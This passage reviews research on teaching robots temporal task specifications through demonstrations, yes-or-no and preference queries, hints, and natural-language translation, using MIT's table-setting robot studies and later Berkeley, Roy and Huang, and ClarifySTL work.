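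A robot could also assume that its teacher is choosing examples on purpose. Shah's research statement reports that people were better than the simulated teacher at training a robot through demonstrations alone, and proposes modeling this tendency so that robots can learn faster from it. But the assumption is risky. In *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, Milli and Dragan (2019) reanalyzed the colored-tile data with a simulated "literal" robot, which assumed that people were only doing the task, and a "pedagogic" robot, which assumed that they were teaching. The pedagogic robot should have done better with people who really were trying to teach, but it identified the true values slightly less often than the literal one, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The pedagogic robot did significantly worse with people who were only doing the task than the literal robot did with people who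 were teaching.

Milli and Dragan also proved that the second kind of mismatch never does better than the first, provided that the robot responds optimally to the person it assumes and that teaching does not harm a literal robot's performance. A literal robot does at least as well with a teacher as with someone who is only doing the task, and no robot can do better than the literal one with the latter, because it was designed for that person. They suspect that the pedagogic robot struggled even with real teachers because people differ in how much they adapt their behavior for a learner, and they found some support for this in the data.

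In their example of the pedagogic robot's weakness, someone walks along a pavement beside some grass. A literal robot draws only a weak conclusion about whether the grass is off limits. A pedagogic robot assumes a teacher would have stepped on the grass if that were allowed, so it firmly concludes that it isn't. The same reasoning would make the confident error worse in the dinner-table task. A robot that expected its teacher to vary everything optional would take a few plate-first demonstrations as strong evidence that the plate had to go first, when the teacher might just have a habit.

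Deliberate variation also has a limit, because teachers have to guess what the robot might misunderstand. They can easily guess that it could read too much into the position of a fork, but a teacher who has never thought of serving a bowl without a plate won't demonstrate it.

### What participants wanted to know

The participants had little information to base their guesses on, because the robot performed its queries without comment. Some asked for a confidence score to tell how well the robot had understood them. Others wanted to know why it made its queries. One asked, "how does the robot decide the order?"

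A confidence score would be easy to add, since the robot already has a probability for each formula, but it would be least reliable where the teacher most needed it. In the simulations, Batch's confidence was about as high as Active's, but Batch was less accurate. In the example with the plate, the score would rise each time the teacher repeated the habit, and a teacher who saw it rising might reasonably stop teaching.

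Giving the robot's reasons for a query looks more useful. Shah and Shah say the comments show a need for algorithms that summarize what a query is meant to teach the robot. For the bowl placed alone, the summary could be as short as "not sure whether the plate is required." Such a summary could help even when the robot isn't asking anything, because a teacher who knows the robot is unsure about the plate can leave it out of the next demonstration.

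## The revised paper, the thesis and later kinds of question

The November 2020 revision of Shah and Shah's paper leaves out the March result in which Batch beat Active, and its user study covers only Active. Someone who reads only the revision will learn that people can teach a robot by judging its queries, but not that the same number of demonstrations had worked better. The revision also omits the finding that the robot was significantly more certain after Batch than after Active (p = 0.011).

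Shah and Shah also weakened a claim in the abstract. In March they wrote that Active achieved "greater" similarity to the teacher's specification in simulation than demonstrations alone, and in November they wrote "equivalent or greater". The weaker wording fits the March simulations of the table-setting formula, which gave no reason to expect Batch to do worse. Their web page for the paper has the March abstract, and the revision's introduction still gives the March average similarity for Active, 0.86.

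The revised study has 27 participants. Fifteen taught the robot in person. They match the March group in number and demographics (10 men and five women, with a median age of 26), so they may be the same people. The other twelve taught it remotely. Ankit Shah writes in his research statement that pandemic restrictions on lab access led to the switch from physical demonstrations to remote commands. Twenty-one of the 27 taught Task 1, and six taught Task 2, in which some objects were optional and others forbidden.

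### Eighty-one tables without a mistake

After each lesson the robot set the table three times, and none of the 81 settings was incorrect. Shah's research statement describes this as every participant teaching the robot to set the table without errors in only five executions.

That result is impressive. On the five-piece table from March, a robot that placed the pieces in random order would get the stack right one time in six, and three times in a row once in 216. If the runs were independent, 81 successes would put the error rate below about 4 percent with 95 percent confidence, but a robot that followed unnecessary constraints would pass this test too.

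Suppose a robot inferred from the lesson that the only acceptable order was fork, knife, dinner plate, small plate, bowl. It would set the table correctly every time, but it would have added seven unnecessary ordering rules to the eight true clauses, for a similarity of 8/15, or 0.53.

The study's own results include milder cases. The true formula ranked first in the robot's belief for 14 of the 21 people on Task 1 and for two of the six on Task 2. In the other 11 lessons, the robot ranked a wrong formula first but still made no mistakes in 33 test runs. The median similarity was 0.83, with an interval from 0.73 to 0.94. On the five-piece table, one unnecessary rule would give a score of 0.89 and two would give 0.80. A missing rule would also lower the score, but it should sometimes lead to an incorrect table, and the robot never set one incorrectly.

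Optional objects should make the problem worse, because the robot has to learn that an object is neither required nor forbidden, yet it can pass every test by always or never laying it. The lower success rate on Task 2 is consistent with this, but with only six people the difference is weak evidence (Fisher's exact test gives p of about 0.19).

Watching for variety in the robot's orders would help a little. The March questionnaire asked participants whether the robot had learned several valid orders and whether it had merely copied them, and their answers didn't differ significantly between protocols. They had seen only three runs per protocol on a task with 20 acceptable orders, so they had little evidence to judge from.

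A tougher test is to have the learner judge executions chosen by someone else. The robot that accepts only one order would fail immediately, because it would reject 19 of the 20 acceptable orders. Shah's research statement describes such a test from the air-combat project. After learning from 25 labeled missions, the inference method agreed with an expert commander's evaluations more than 95 percent of the time, while standard sequence classifiers barely beat chance. Nobody reported a test of this kind for the table-setting robots.

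### Letting the robot choose between a demonstration and a query

According to the research statement, queries worked far better than demonstrations in simulation, but people taught better through demonstrations than the simulated teacher did. Both findings can be true because the simulated teacher didn't choose its examples to be helpful. The value of a query therefore depends on what the teacher would have demonstrated instead.

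In his 2021 thesis, Ankit Shah had the robot itself work out whether a demonstration or an assessment would do more to refine its belief, and then request that one. Shah varied both the measure of information and how selectively the teacher chose examples. He found that a robot free to choose could converge on the true specification even when the teacher didn't pick helpful examples.

The fork, bowl and plate example suggests why this could work. The robot again assigns a probability of 0.3 to formula 1, which makes the plate compulsory. The table compares the expected information from one more demonstration with that from the query in which the robot places only the bowl, assuming the robot knows what kind of teacher it has.

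| If the plate is optional, the teacher | Information from a demonstration, in bits | Information from the query, in bits |
|---|---|---|
| Always lays it first, out of habit | 0 | 0.88 |
| Leaves it out half the time | 0.23 | 0.88 |
| Always leaves it out, to make the point | 0.88 | 0.88 |

The query is always at least as good as a demonstration here because there are only two formulas to distinguish. With many candidates, a demonstration can be better, because a yes-or-no answer carries at most one bit, while a single well-chosen sequence on the five-piece table can contradict as many as seven unintended ordering rules.

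The assumption about knowing the teacher matters, however, because a robot that mistook the teacher's habit for deliberate teaching would learn the wrong rule from a demonstration. A query is safer because the robot doesn't have to guess why the teacher chose the example.

### Asking which of two is better

Researchers outside MIT have questioned whether people are good at judging executions. In *Learning Formal Specifications from Membership and Preference Queries*, Shah, Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2023) cite earlier studies in which people made fewer errors when they compared two options than when they labeled one. The first author is Ameesh Shah of the University of California, Berkeley, not Ankit Shah. The learner can use either a membership query, in which a person says whether an execution is acceptable, or a preference query, in which the person says which of two executions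 is better. The MIT robot's query is a membership query.

To learn rules from preferences, the learner needs an assumption about how "better" relates to "acceptable". Ameesh Shah and colleagues assume that the teacher never prefers an unacceptable execution to an acceptable one. So if the teacher prefers A to B, the learner can discard every candidate specification that allows B but forbids A.

This works less well on unnecessary rules. Suppose the robot asks whether the plate and bowl together are better than the bowl alone. If the teacher prefers the bowl alone, or thinks the two are equally good, the answer rules out formula 1, which allows only the plate and bowl together. But if the teacher prefers the plate and bowl, both formulas remain possible, since someone can like having a plate without requiring one. A yes-or-no question about whether the bowl alone is acceptable would have decided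 between the formulas, whatever the answer.

The difficulty is general. Ameesh Shah and colleagues point out that comparing two executions is guaranteed to distinguish two specifications if each specification allows the execution that the other forbids and the teacher can rank the two. An over-constrained formula and the true one never meet this condition, because the true formula allows everything that the stricter one does. Preferences can still expose an unnecessary rule, but only if the teacher happens to prefer an execution that breaks the rule to one that follows it.

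To choose between the two kinds of question, the learner takes two candidates that fit all the answers so far and finds a few executions on which they differ. It then picks the best membership query and the best preference query, estimates how many candidates each would leave, and weighs that against the effort of asking. A bandit algorithm, which learns from experience which of several options works best, makes the final choice. If a teacher keeps answering that two executions can't be compared, the learner shifts toward membership queries.

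In the robot experiment, the learner already knew that it had to avoid lava and reach a charging tile. It had to discover that after crossing water it must visit a dryer before recharging. Raising the penalty for membership queries reduced their number. Each time the penalty doubled, the learner needed about two extra comparisons for every membership query it avoided.

Ameesh Shah's Berkeley dissertation, *Learning to Solve Long-Horizon Tasks with Formal Logic and Structured Feedback* (2026), gives fuller results for seven standard test languages, each a simple rule for accepting or rejecting strings of symbols. The table covers the three languages with the most pronounced trade-off between the two kinds of question. A membership query counts as 8 and a comparison as 1, and the last two columns are calculated from those weights.

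| Language | Membership queries when used alone | Membership queries when mixed | Comparisons when mixed | Cost alone | Cost mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 16.6 | 6.8 | 84.3 | 133 | 139 |
| 5 | 11.4 | 4.2 | 9.1 | 91 | 43 |
| 7 | 18.7 | 12.2 | 78.7 | 150 | 176 |

On language 5, the mixture's cost was less than half as high. On languages 4 and 7, its cost was higher by the method's own measure, and few people would answer 80 comparisons to avoid ten yes-or-no questions. On the other four languages, its cost was lower, sometimes only slightly.

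The Berkeley learner handles mistakes better than the MIT robot. If a teacher prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A, the learner detects the contradiction and drops the answers responsible. In a test on one language with up to 20 percent wrong answers, it needed more queries as the error rate rose. It would still miss an error that contradicts no other answer, such as a mistaken first rejection of the lone bowl.

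A program answered all the questions in these experiments, including a third kind that few people could answer. For that kind, the program had to say whether a proposed specification was exactly right and, if not, give an example that proved it wrong. The baselines were membership queries alone and L*, a classic algorithm for learning state machines from queries. No experiment had people teach by demonstration only, so the case for using preferences to teach temporal rules rests on what people did in other settings.

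### Asking what was wrong

If a teacher only labels an attempt "unacceptable", the robot has to guess the reason. When a teacher wants a plate and a bowl in any order and rejects the bowl alone, the MIT robot in the earlier example wrongly becomes nearly certain that the plate has to come first. Roy and Huang (2026), in *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries*, let the teacher add a hint. A first-level hint names the kind of problem, such as a missing event or a wrong order, and a second-level hint describes the requirement itself. For the rejected bowl, "something is missing" would be enough to direct the learner toward the right rule.

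Roy and Huang's learner also addresses the other half of that problem, the absence of the right formula from the MIT robot's candidates. It lists every formula up to a size limit, as many as 5.1 million in their experiments, and removes those that conflict with the teacher's labels. It starts from the smallest formula that fits, whereas the MIT robot favors the formula with the most clauses. It then picks a rival and looks for an execution on which the two formulas differ. The teacher's label for that execution eliminates at least one of them. If no such execution exists, the formulas are equivalent, and the learner drops the rival without a query to the teacher.

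Roy and Huang proved that this procedure finds the target if the target is within the size limit and the learner compares all the rivals. They contrasted it with an earlier method by Gavran and colleagues, which starts from one example and a description in ordinary language. Users then judge behaviors that separate a small set of candidate formulas, which might not include the right one.

In one of Roy and Huang's examples, a delivery robot has to deliver each object before it picks up another. The learner needed 16 labels with a hint and 20 without. It identified each of 36 target formulas, using an initial sample of ten labeled executions and an average of 6.2 further queries when executions could be any sequence of events. It needed an average of 2.5 further queries when it could ask only about executions possible in a given environment. Correct hints saved up to 16 percent of the queries,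 a modest saving if the teacher has to put a rule into words to get it.

The teacher's labels have to be correct. The learner permanently discards any formula that conflicts with a label, so a single wrong label would eliminate the true formula. If the learner uses hints only to decide which rival formulas to consider first, a wrong hint can slow the learner down but can't prevent it from finding the true formula. The teacher was again a program, and there was no demonstrations-only control.

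### Starting from a sentence

Teachers who can put a requirement into words might as well start by doing so. Ankit Shah's work went in this direction after he left MIT. By December 2022 he was a postdoctoral researcher at Brown University. In a talk announced by GRASP (2022), the robotics laboratory at the University of Pennsylvania, he presented the teaching framework along with newer work on applying what a robot learned in one task to related tasks without further training. His publication list also includes *Lang2LTL*, which uses large language models to translate natural language commands into temporal specifications.

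A short command can settle what demonstrations leave open. "Put out a bowl, and a plate if you like" makes it clear that the plate is optional, which no number of demonstrations could show if the teacher always used a plate. But commands can also be ambiguous. "Put out the plate and the bowl" may or may not mean that the plate must go first.

*Structural-Ambiguity-Aware Translation from Natural Language to Signal Temporal Logic* (2026) deals with this by keeping several readings of an ambiguous sentence instead of choosing one during parsing, much as the MIT robot keeps several formulas in its belief. Signal temporal logic is related to LTL but adds time limits and measured quantities, so it can express requirements such as "within four seconds, the engine speed drops below 2,700 rpm."

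*ClarifySTL* (Fang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model that generates questions for the user before it writes the formula. The model first checks for vagueness, meaning missing information about times, numbers or conditions, and requests those details. It then checks for ambiguity. If it finds any, it writes several candidate formulas, translates each back into ordinary language, compares them with the original sentence and generates a question about the part that needs clarifying. The MIT robot chooses its queries on a similar principle, but ClarifySTL's user answers in words and has to know the exact answer, including any numbers.

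On two benchmarks, ClarifySTL's formulas were 12 to 14 percent more accurate than those of the best existing translator. Human evaluators judged more than 93 percent of its questions effective. The evaluation compared ClarifySTL with other ways of translating text, so it doesn't show whether users would have done better by demonstrating what they wanted.

A worked example from the paper shows how a specification can go wrong even after good questions and clear answers. The user wants a second signal to decrease for 30 seconds if a first signal exceeds 0.2 at some time between 10 and 150 seconds. The system asks by how much, and the user answers 0.5. It then asks when the 30 seconds begin, and the user answers that they begin when the first signal first exceeds 0.2. But the formula that Fang and colleagues print requires the second signal to stay below 0.5, not to fall by 0.5, and it starts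 the 30 seconds at time zero. A user who can't read temporal logic couldn't notice these errors from the formula, but might well spot them in an execution that satisfied it, with the second signal held below 0.5 for the first 30 seconds and unconstrained after that.
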